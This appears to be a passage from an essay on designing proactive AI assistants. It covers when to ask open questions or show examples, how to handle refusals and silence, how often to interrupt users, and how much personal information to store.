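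Asking open questions before making suggestions gives people a chance to form their own ideas. Naaman similarly told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. But open questions are the hardest kind for hesitant users, and Saracay and colleagues found that nobody in their study could manage on questions alone. They also tested shopping assistants with simulated users who had to learn their own preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given the user's full preferences at the start, but after five turns of conversation, users ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time, partly because the assistant had taught them too little.

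*When and How to Ask* (2026) reports that questions about features suit the start of a conversation, while examples work better once people have a clearer idea of what they want. It would be sensible for an assistant to ask one open question, then offer a few widely different examples, always with "none of these" as a choice. This should limit how much the assistant steers people, but it still needs testing against an assistant that suggests things straight away.

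The writing and shopping experiments both suggest that warnings and labels are weak protection. Rules on what the assistant may do matter more, because if it is never told to favour a sponsor, there is much less to warn users about.

Refusing should take one tap, and the assistant should remember the refusal. Silence is harder to interpret. Only about 16% of the automatically enrolled parents in Washington asked for the alerts to continue, so treating silence as "no" would have ended a service that was helping children in most of these families. It seems reasonable to keep sending weekly alerts about a child's missing homework when parents don't reply. An assistant that asks adults about their private lives has less justification for interrupting them, and should stop after one or two unanswered offers.

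Limiting how often the assistant speaks up would help with both dependence and annoyance, particularly if it did so only at natural breaks in someone's work. Users should be able to change these settings later, because people learn what suits them. Participants in *Elicitive User Interfaces* began to develop preferences about how the system should ask them things only as they gained experience with it.

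An assistant that forgets everything protects privacy, but it has to ask the same questions again and cannot tailor its offers. An assistant could instead store a person's goal without the reason for it, for instance that someone wants an evening course but not that they are getting divorced. People should also be able to read and delete what it has stored about them.
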